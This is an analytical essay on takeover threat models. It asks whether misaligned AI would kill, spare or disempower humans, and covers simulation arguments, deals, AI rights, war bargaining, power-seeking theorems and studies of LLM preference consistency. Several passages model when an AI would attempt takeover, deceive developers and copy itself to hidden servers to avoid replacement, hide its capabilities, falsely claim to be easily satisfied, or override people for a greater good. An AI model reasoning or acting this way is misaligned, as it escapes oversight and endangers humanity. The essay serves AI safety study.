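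The difficulty is different while the AI is young, because people might switch it off, so it stands to lose far more than a billionth of its resources by sparing them. Suppose that leaving people free gives them a 1% chance of switching it off, and that killing them would carry no risk except the 0.5% chance of a judge. The AI then loses 10 million units on average if it spares them and 5 million if it kills them, so it kills them. Turchin agrees that an AI is most dangerous when it is young. He hopes that it will also be most suspicious then, because young AIs are simpler to simulate and so more likely to be in a test. But that is also when an AI has the most to lose by sparing people.

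### Very small probabilities

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous fortune. If you decide by multiplying the fortune by the chance that he is honest, he can always name a sum large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Several critics think the letters use the same kind of argument on an AI.

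Turchin's letter illustrates the danger. He claims that at least one of several remarkable things is true of him, for example that he is the only real player in the simulation or that he can work miracles. He also claims that he can give infinite utility to any AI that spends part of its resources on benevolence. He says he wants to make these claims before somebody with worse intentions does. But if an AI gave in to them, anyone who could invent a bigger promise could control it. Exploiting such an AI would be easier than running a money pump, so selection ought to remove this weakness quickly.

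An agent could protect itself by ignoring any probability below some limit. With a limit of one in a million, it would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of a judge but still act on Turchin's 0.5%. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show that the chance of a judge is large enough for a sensible agent to take seriously. Turchin thinks it is, since he puts the chance of being in a simulation above one half. The case for aliens who are watching Earth and care about its inhabitants is much weaker.

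Adding up many weak reasons doesn't avoid the problem. Turchin offers about 40 and hopes that together they amount to something, but anyone can write a list for the other side. One reply to the *Appeal* borrows its main title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. It sets out to address each of the original arguments and adds a few against preserving humanity, while admitting that some of the original reasons are valid.

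### Alive but powerless

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not protect people much. An AI could satisfy a judge who objected only to extinction by keeping a few humans on a space station. Turchin estimates that a base of several thousand tons or less could support a small group, and that a few milligrams of computing material could hold the information about humanity. He advises the AI to preserve the Earth, but admits that this option would require the AI to give up the most and that an AI in a hurry to expand might dismantle the planet. He also quotes a reader's suggestion that AIs might treat us as we treat wildlife, livestock or pets.

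But how much an AI can easily give up depends on how much it has. A millionth of a galaxy's resources is the energy of about 100,000 stars. Turchin hopes for a world where people are free and death is preventable, and which most people now living would agree isn't hell. The AI could easily provide this, but the argument gives it a reason to do so only if it expects the judge to care about how people live. One reader of the *Appeal* worried that such arguments might persuade an AI to preserve humans without making their lives worth living, which could be worse than extinction.

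An AI would give up more by letting people keep power than by keeping them comfortable. Suppose humans could still overrule the AI, and this reduced what it could expect to achieve by 10%. It would then leave them independent only if it thought there was more than a 10% chance of a judge who insisted on it. An AI that took control of the world and then looked after everyone would still have disempowered them, which counts as undermining humans in step 4. The argument from possible judges therefore gives us much more reason to think an AI might not kill us than to think it might not take over.

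### Cooperating with agents one will never meet

An AI might also restrain itself without expecting a judge. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason alike. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments again, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent that thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability s can expect 3s if it cooperates and s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s, if it defects. It does better by cooperating if s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

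The agent's choice is evidence of what its partner will do, but it doesn't cause the partner to do anything. In the same way, my answer to a sum is evidence of what another competent person will answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality. In *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, Gloor (2017) explains that two deterministic reasoners who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

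Oesterheld combines this with the idea that the universe, or multiverse, is probably so large that it contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. Suppose there is a paperclip maximiser here and a thumbtack maximiser so far away that they can never exchange a signal. Because of the metals available, each can make either 100 of its own product or 150 of the other's. If each makes its own product, there will be 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, but if each makes the other's, there will be 150 of both. A paperclip maximiser that was confident enough that the two reason alike would make thumbtacks, because it would expect the thumbtack maximiser to make paperclips, even though it would never see them.

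When there are many agents with many goals, the same reasoning favours a compromise that gives some weight to each goal. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It would make an agent behave somewhat impartially towards agents with other goals without changing what it wants, whereas copying produced impartiality only between copies.

Whether an AI would cooperate in this way depends on its decision theory, meaning its rule for choosing between actions. According to Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that gives it the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory tells it to do the same while holding fixed everything outside its control. The distant thumbtack maximiser is outside the paperclip maximiser's control, so a causal agent makes paperclips. (A causal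 agent can still accept the simulation argument, because if it is in a test, its behaviour really does cause the reward.)

Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an agent choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure is running. It therefore supports cooperation with agents who use the same procedure, but not with agents whose choices merely happen to match. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the dispute over the theory with a game in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if it expects the player to take only that box. A second box always holds $1,000. Players who take one box usually leave with the million, while those who take both usually leave with $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. The post replies that, with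 the money in plain view, taking both always yields $1,000 more.

Agents that cooperate in this way needn't be generally friendly. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares calls the belief that they would be a common confusion. He was responding partly to a suggestion that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Selection also gives little reason to expect such cooperation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if these decision theories maximise expected utility in their own sense, agents who follow them won't necessarily acquire more resources. An AI that makes thumbtacks for a distant stranger has less metal than a rival that doesn't, and its reward arrives where no developer or customer can see it.

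### Would humans be among the parties?

Humans make poor partners for evidential cooperation. Few people have heard of this kind of reasoning, and an AI's decision to spare them would give it very little evidence about what people elsewhere were deciding. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that the less similar two agents' decision procedures are, the less cooperation the theory recommends. An AI would find closer matches among other AIs.

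The AI might still help people who can never repay it. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld argues that an agent can benefit from helping someone powerless, because its choice makes it more likely that other agents in similar positions will help it. For example, a weak paperclip maximiser elsewhere may be at the mercy of a strong AI that is reasoning about the same question. For this to protect humans, the strong AI here would have to see them as relevantly like that weak paperclip maximiser. It might instead help only weak agents that reason as it does, which would leave humans out.

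People could have a stronger claim if some human civilisations elsewhere kept control of their AIs, because those civilisations would have resources to offer. The *Appeal* suggests that humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse might do things that an unaligned AI wanted if it kept the humans in its own branch alive. Suppose people keep control in one world out of a thousand, each world has a billion units of resources, and the people who keep control spend a thousandth of theirs on the goals of the AIs that took over the other 999. Each of those AIs gains about 1,000 units and gives up 1 to spare its own humans. The successful civilisation could easily spare its share too, if human values are as easily satisfied as Bostrom thinks.

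But both sides would have to be good at predicting each other. The successful humans would want to pay only AIs that had spared people, and they could never visit those worlds to check. An AI that could convince them it had spared people, and still kill everyone, would collect the payment and save its 1 unit. Even if the deal worked, the people living under the AI would have no part in negotiating it. The humans elsewhere could decide how many lives to pay for and how well the AI had to treat the people it spared.

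## Compromise or takeover: what a cautious AI would choose

People can bargain with an AI directly, without relying on hidden judges or distant civilisations. They could offer it money, computing power or a share of economic output if it doesn't try to take over. A cautious AI might accept, since it could lose everything in a failed takeover. Its choice depends on how much more it would want after accepting the offer, how likely a takeover is to succeed, and how safe it would be if it complied.

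### What a small share is worth

In a simple example, an AI chooses between a deal that gives it 1% of all available resources and a takeover attempt that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would attempt the takeover if its chance of success were above 1%, because its expected share from the attempt equals that chance.

An easily satisfied agent could have the utility function x/(x + 0.001), where x is its share. This function is concave, rising steeply and then flattening. A share of 0.1% gives the agent a utility of 0.5, 1% gives it about 0.909, and owning everything gives it only 0.999. It attacks if p × 0.999 is more than 0.909, so it needs a chance of success above about 91%.

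This calculation assumes that the AI is safe if it complies. Suppose instead that there is a probability r that its developers replace it anyway and it gets nothing. If d is the share on offer and u is the agent's utility function, the agent attacks when

p > (1 − r) × u(d) / u(1).

The table gives the chance of success above which each agent attacks.

| Utility of a share x | Deal of 0.1% | Deal of 1% | Deal of 10% | Deal of 1%, with a 40% chance of replacement |
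|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| √x | 3% | 10% | 32% | 6% |
| x/(x + 0.001) | 50% | 91% | 99% | 55% |

The logarithmic agent from the casino would never attack, because an attack might leave it with nothing, which it treats as infinitely bad. But if complying might also leave it with nothing, both choices are infinitely bad and the theory can't rank them.

Caution delays an attack but does not permanently prevent one. If an easily satisfied agent has a 5% chance of a successful takeover today, and its odds double every year, it would accept a safe deal of 1% of everything for seven years and attack during the eighth. People could delay the attack further by offering more, and at first a small increase would be enough. The agent would settle for about 1.3% when its chance of success reached 93%, but it would want 9% when its chance was 99%, and half of everything at 99.9%.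 An agent that values every unit equally would want 93% of everything when its chance was 93%.

### When complying is dangerous

Developers replace their AI systems often, and an AI with unusual goals can't count on its replacement to share them. If complying carries a 40% chance of replacement, the easily satisfied agent attacks once its chance of success reaches 55%, instead of waiting for 91%. In the example with doubling odds, it would attack in the fifth year instead of the eighth.

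Caution can even cause an AI to turn against people when a bolder one would not. Suppose an AI that stays with its developers has a 60% chance of eventually receiving a 10% share and a 40% chance of being replaced. It could instead deceive them and copy itself to hidden servers, for a 90% chance of a 1% share. An agent that values every unit equally stays, because its expected share is 6% if it stays and 0.9% if it escapes. For the easily satisfied agent, staying is worth about 0.59 and escaping about 0.82, so its caution leads it to escape and give up most of its expected gain.

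Rival AIs create a similar danger. A page on instrumental convergence from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website points out that an AI would prefer people not to build competitors, which might destroy it or force it to share resources. The AI doesn't control when those competitors arrive, so it may act before it is ready. An AI that would have waited for a 91% chance of success might accept a much lower chance if it expected a stronger rival next month.

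The deal also deters an AI only if it would lose everything by failing. Suppose a thousand copies with a common goal share the 1% equally, and one of them attempts a takeover. If it fails, people delete that copy and withdraw its thousandth of the share, but let the others keep theirs. Failure lowers the copies' joint utility by less than 0.0001, while success would raise it by about 0.09. Even an easily satisfied agent would attack if its chance of success exceeded about 0.1%. To deter it, people would have to make the whole deal depend on every copy's behaviour.

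### Building caution in

Developers might try to make AIs risk-averse on purpose. Selection is unlikely to produce risk aversion, because no AI gets to practise takeovers over many rounds. Making AIs risk-averse is attractive because they would not have to care about people, only be satisfied with a share that people can spare.

But developers would have trouble checking whether they had succeeded. The easily satisfied agent is cautious only about enormous stakes. Given a choice between a millionth of all resources for certain and a coin toss for three millionths or nothing, it takes the coin toss, just as an agent that values every unit equally would. Ordinary business decisions therefore wouldn't reveal which kind of agent the developers had built. They could ask it about imaginary takeovers, but an AI that wanted everything would have good reason to claim it was easily satisfied.

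The caution would also have to cover everything the AI wants. An AI that cares little about money beyond its first million might still want to prove as many theorems as possible, and could then use every computer on Earth. An AI that is satisfied with 1% still wants to keep it, like the agent that endlessly rechecks its 32 paperclips. It may see people as a threat to what it has, particularly if they have broken agreements before.

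### Legal rights for AIs

People could also leave the AI's goals alone and make complying safer and more rewarding for it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this by law. They consider AIs that have goals somewhat different from ours, can reason strategically, and are at least moderately good at getting things done in the world.

Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though both would prefer peace.

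Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down looks more promising, but Salib and Goldstein doubt it would work on its own. People couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs became more powerful, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

They recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer drug. Each trade leaves both sides slightly better off, and over many years the gains could far exceed what either side could win by fighting.

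The payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments can illustrate the change, with peace as cooperation and attack as defection. Suppose trade is worth another 4 to each side as long as both are peaceful. Mutual peace then yields 7 instead of 3, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting back, because it gets 1 instead of 0. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below two-thirds. Trade makes peace rational for sides that already have some trust in each other, but it doesn't create that trust.

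Rights would also make takeover less attractive to the AI. If they reduced its chance of being replaced from 40% to 5%, the easily satisfied agent's takeover threshold would rise from 55% to about 86%. Even a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability might prefer to earn money and buy wire, because theft could lead people to switch it off.

An AI indifferent to people will look for profitable ways to break whatever rules they set, but some rules give it stronger reasons to do so than others. Letting an AI own property gives it something to lose by rebelling, which an AI that expects deletion doesn't have. It also no longer has to hide its savings, though it may still evade taxes, commit fraud or secretly build weapons. Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AIs, and they don't claim that rights alone would prevent catastrophe.

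Their proposal depends on people having something to sell. They argue that people could have something to sell for a long time, even if AIs became better than us at every valuable task. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or repair 10 machines, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or repair 5 machines. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 units of research, while the person gives up only a fifth of a unit. The AI gains by hiring the person to do repairs for anything less than 10 units each. Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

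But comparative advantage shows only that an AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring him. It might do better still by taking the land and electricity he lives on and using them to run another AI. An AI that could do this safely would again be an agent that profits by removing its partner.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be foolish to rely on a deal with an AI that will become much stronger. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a young AI that people can still shut down. The AI asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence and promises to spend a large fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

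They expect the AI to break this promise. They think humans have a sense of honour because a dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to work out exactly when a good reputation would benefit us. AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because people could no longer punish it.

A sincere offer might not help either. Suppose that in two months a reckless company will build a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. The young AI offers its developers a deal that would save everyone, and it can bind itself to keep its side. Its developers still can't tell whether the commitment will last once the AI is much more intelligent. As far as they know, it may be lying or wrong about how it will think in future. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would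 have no way to check the tools.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing, so he should buy only if he thinks the car is at least 80% likely to work. If the salesman can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, he will sell him a broken one, though the same salesman may be honest with a mechanic.

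AIs may be able to inspect one another's code to check whether they will cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FairBot, a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is different. People can't verify what an AI will do in this way, so two superintelligences could make binding agreements that leave us out.

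This is a strong reason not to give an AI power now in return for a reward later, but a weaker objection to small trades in which each side delivers its part immediately. *If Anyone Builds It* says that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but that this probably wouldn't bind their more intelligent successors, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs that still have something to fear from humans, so they and the book could both be right about different stages of AI development.

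The history of colonialism suggests how one stage might lead to the next. Europeans made treaties with Native American tribes and broke many of them once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares also insist that people should keep their own promises to AIs as a moral matter. People have a practical reason to do so too, since an AI that has seen them break small promises will expect them to break large ones.

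### Why both sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should normally be able to find a settlement that they both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight despite this. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post about rivalry between states, he found two main reasons. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may gain by misrepresenting, and they can't always commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Goldstein (2025) applies this approach to AIs of roughly human-level power in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

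Suppose humans and AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting a war. If the AIs have a 30% chance of winning everything, they can expect 20 units from war (30 − 10), and the humans can expect 60 (70 − 10). Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement that gave the AIs between 20 and 40 units.

Now suppose the AIs believe their chance of winning is 60%, while the humans still believe it is 30%. The AIs won't accept less than 50 units and the humans won't accept less than 60, but there are only 100 to divide. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence very differently. Demonstrating a capability can also eliminate it. For example, if an AI proved that it could break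 into a power grid, engineers would fix the weakness it had used.

The two sides may also fight when they agree on the current odds of winning but can't make a binding agreement about the future. Suppose the AIs have a 30% chance of winning this year but will have an 80% chance next year. By then they can expect 70 units from war and won't settle for less, which leaves the humans at most 30. The humans can expect 60 by attacking now. If the AIs can't commit to not demanding more next year, the humans have reason to attack this year. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which would make this problem worse. AIs that foresee an attack also have reason to hide their progress, which makes the two sides likely to disagree about the odds as well.

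Caution would help here if people could recognise it. With a 30% chance of taking everything, the easily satisfied agent would settle for about 0.04% of all resources, and with an 80% chance it would settle for about 0.4%. It might ask for more, but people would have much less to fear from letting it grow stronger. But an AI that wanted everything would also claim to be easily satisfied if doing so stopped people from attacking it.

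Goldstein adds that humans and AIs might find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, or to stay on their own side of a border. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would have no obvious matching promise to make. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, measuring their capabilities better, limiting how fast those capabilities grow, and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. Limiting growth would directly address the shift in power. If the AIs' chance of winning stayed at 30%, the settlement that suited both sides this year would still suit them next year.

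More capable agents might solve some of these problems by inspecting each other's code. But an AI that let people inspect its code would also show them how to attack it, and it might not take that risk while it was still weak. Inspection also wouldn't help if one side simply wanted the other to suffer.

Avoiding war isn't enough to protect people, either. If 100 units were at stake, the AIs had a 99% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting, the AIs could expect 98 units from war and the humans could expect nothing. Because the AIs wouldn't settle for less than 98 units, a peaceful settlement could leave humans with 2 at most. Goldstein limits his model to AIs that aren't vastly stronger than us, because vastly stronger ones would have little reason to negotiate with us.

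### When the AI is sure to win

An AI that is sure to win will compare a deal with the best it could do without one. For example, it might learn something useful by keeping people alive and observing them, but it might learn more by scanning their brains and simulating many more people in many more situations.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this comparison mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the final state of each one. It can use resources from one region to change another. They proved that if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can get better results overall by using that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

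They illustrate this with a simple universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently burnt. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a bit and spends a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains four 0s, and people live in another region of four bits. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of theirs, it can change all four of its own. Even if the agent can find energy elsewhere, it will still use the people's bits as long as it gains more than it spends.

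Caring about people a little doesn't necessarily save them. In a further theorem, Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare what the agent gains elsewhere with the most it could lose, by its own values, from changes in the people's region. In the example, it gains two 1s elsewhere. If the worst that could happen to the people mattered to it only as much as one 1, it would burn their bits anyway. The agent could also harm people by caring about their region in the wrong way. If it wanted 1s there too, it would change or burn nearly every 0, which would be terrible for people who needed a mixture of 0s and 1s.

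The model has no risk and nobody who can fight back, so it describes an AI whose takeover is certain to succeed. The shape of that AI's utility function hardly matters. The easily satisfied agent gains only 0.09 by moving from 1% to everything, but it gives up nothing for that gain when p is 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people for as long as trade brought it more than force, but they think it is reasonable to expect this only if the AI isn't much more powerful than all of humanity.

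### How strong is the temptation?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model that doesn't divide the world into regions or assume anything about resources. He defines power as the ability to choose among a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the first position. If the first position also extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept some risk to reach it.

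Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where that outcome has a 25% chance instead of 11%. If "more power" is supposed to predict which position an agent will choose, we can't say which position offers more without knowing something about what the agent wants.

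An easily satisfied AI, content with almost any outcome, wants power mainly to protect itself against the few outcomes that would leave it with nothing. It isn't necessarily harmless, because people may be able to cause one of those outcomes by shutting it down.

Tarsney finds that these difficulties matter much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome will get the one it most prefers, whatever that is. Such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and nobody can hope to control everything, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what an AI will do. This fits the model of the deal, in which an AI's caution makes a large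 difference until it is almost sure to win.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so polite that each would accept anything another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and weren't willing to give in, one could gain power only by reducing the others' power.

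Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful for most goals, agents won't necessarily pursue it at everyone else's expense. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that AI threatens humanity requires showing that many intelligent agents would pursue power to an extent that would permanently disempower us if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks nobody has adequately defended it.

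One common defence is that developers will build misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from the ones people want them to have. Thorstad replies that the difference would have to be very large. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't conquer the world to make people drink more of it. In a more alarming example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI that must cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that modern systems understand instructions too well to follow them so literally. But a system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real power.

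Thorstad's objections to the mathematical arguments are stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states, the agent does better by keeping its options open. They took this to mean that most such agents would avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there, so developers could make AIs harmless by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because the agent would see that these states are much alike, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

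Thorstad also questions whether results about "most" assignments of rewards apply to actual AIs. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. AI training doesn't assign goals at random either, a point also made by a critic of Gallow's use of random desires, but that doesn't show that training will produce good goals.

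Thorstad's argument also gives little reason to hope that prudence alone would protect us. He leaves the bank alone because of his values, and would do so even if robbing it were safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also allow that an agent will leave people's resources alone if it cares enough about what happens to those people. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about how likely developers are to produce such an agent.

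### An AI that overrides people for the greater good

Even if an AI's values matter more than its caution, impartial values might not make it safe. An AI that gave everyone's interests the same weight as its own would never infect billions of people to satisfy a badly worded instruction, because it would count their suffering, but it might still take power from them.

In his example, Russell mentions that someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, or about 9 million people a year. Suppose an impartial AI could find a cure five years earlier by seizing the world's hospitals and experimenting on a million people without their consent. Even if all of them died, the earlier cure would save about 45 million lives. An AI that simply added up everyone's interests would do it.

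The same reasoning could lead an impartial AI to attempt a takeover. It might see a 10% chance that people will cause a disaster that kills all 8 billion of them, and believe that taking control would reduce the chance to 1%. Success would save 720 million lives on average. If a failed attempt would kill 10 million people, the AI should try once its chance of success passes 10/730, or about 1.4%. The selfish but easily satisfied AI would have waited until its chance was 91%. A 1% share gives the selfish AI nearly everything it wants, but no such share would satisfy the impartial AI, because it would still have billions of people to protect.

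Doubt about its own judgement could stop an impartial AI from attempting a takeover. Suppose it thinks there is some chance that it has misunderstood what is good for people, and that its rule would then be as bad as everyone dying. If it puts that chance above about 9%, the expected harm of a successful takeover exceeds the benefit, so it won't try, however likely it is to succeed. But an AI with very good evidence for its other beliefs may also become confident that it understands what is good for people.

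Much also depends on whether the AI is impartial between people's interests or between their goals. Most people want a say in how the world is run, even if someone else would run it better. An AI that gave weight to that goal would have more reason to leave them in charge, but it could still override them if it thought the benefits were large enough.

People would be safer with an AI that refused to seize power whatever the benefits, much as a doctor may refuse to operate on an unwilling patient even to save his life. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to power-seeking itself, but points out that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it. Developers who wanted an AI to have this aversion would therefore have to train it to.

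## What current AI systems show

Developers already train AI systems to have some dispositions and lack others, and researchers have begun to measure the results. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which are trained first to predict human writing and then to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. These models haven't been through anything like the casino or a long-running market, but they are the most capable general-purpose agents available to study.

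### Do preferences become more consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events. The 500 events included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, allowing each utility to vary randomly around an average. For example, if two events have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each varies with a variance of one half, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

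More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires.

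This seems to give step 1 some support, although no trader had exploited the models to make them consistent. The test shows only that a model's choices among these events fit together, not that the same values would guide it in new cases.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making some of the events gradually better or worse. If a model prefers a vaccine that protects half its recipients over a new public park, for example, it should also prefer a vaccine that protects nearly all of them over the same park. The researchers built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an event ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the event as the event improved.

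Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was only 59.5%. The models did understand the ladders, since they chose the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3% of the time when they saw both side by side.

The pass rate makes the models look less consistent than they are, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 60% of the comparisons would pass. The test can also be too lenient, since a model passes if it always chooses the statement, however weak. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but on average its choices barely changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

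Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model scored higher than the largest. Reasoning, or working through a problem in writing before answering, helped more. It raised the largest model's score from 41.3% to 58.6% and the smallest model's from 25.3% to 58.2%, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores were especially low for statements about religion and personal freedom, topics people disagree about in their writing. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found similar inconsistency in moral dilemmas. The choices of five models fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 60% of the sets of dilemmas, and no model was consistent in all 12 of its sets.

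Forcing a model to choose can also hide a lack of preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Some of these answers may reflect preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, while others may reflect indifference or tact learned in training. Researchers could partly separate gaps from indifference by improving one option slightly, as with the extra dollar.

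### Do mistakes become more systematic?

An AI's preferences could form a perfect ranking and its behaviour could still be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore studied whether models that make mistakes make the same ones each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much it varies between attempts. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If it picks a different option almost every time, its error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

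The researchers tested several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, this share fell slightly in most of them, so longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more erratic.

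In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though that trend was noisy.

A model can become more incoherent by this measure while becoming more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, so variance makes up 25% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 6, so variance makes up 75%. The larger model's total error is a fifth of the small model's, and its behaviour varies less, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

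Mazeika and colleagues could therefore be right that preferences become more consistent while Hägele and colleagues are right that errors often become less systematic. The first group combined many answers and checked whether the results formed a ranking. The second group studied the variation that this procedure averages out, mostly on tasks with a known right answer. For example, a model might choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Its ranking is transitive, but each time it chooses, it has a 30 to 40% chance of picking the option it ranks lower. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating a model's preferences and its random lapses together.

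Random errors matter for safety because a takeover would probably require many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a 1,000-step plan without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the optimistic argument and Bostrom's warnings both describe an agent that is better at pursuing goals than real AIs will be.

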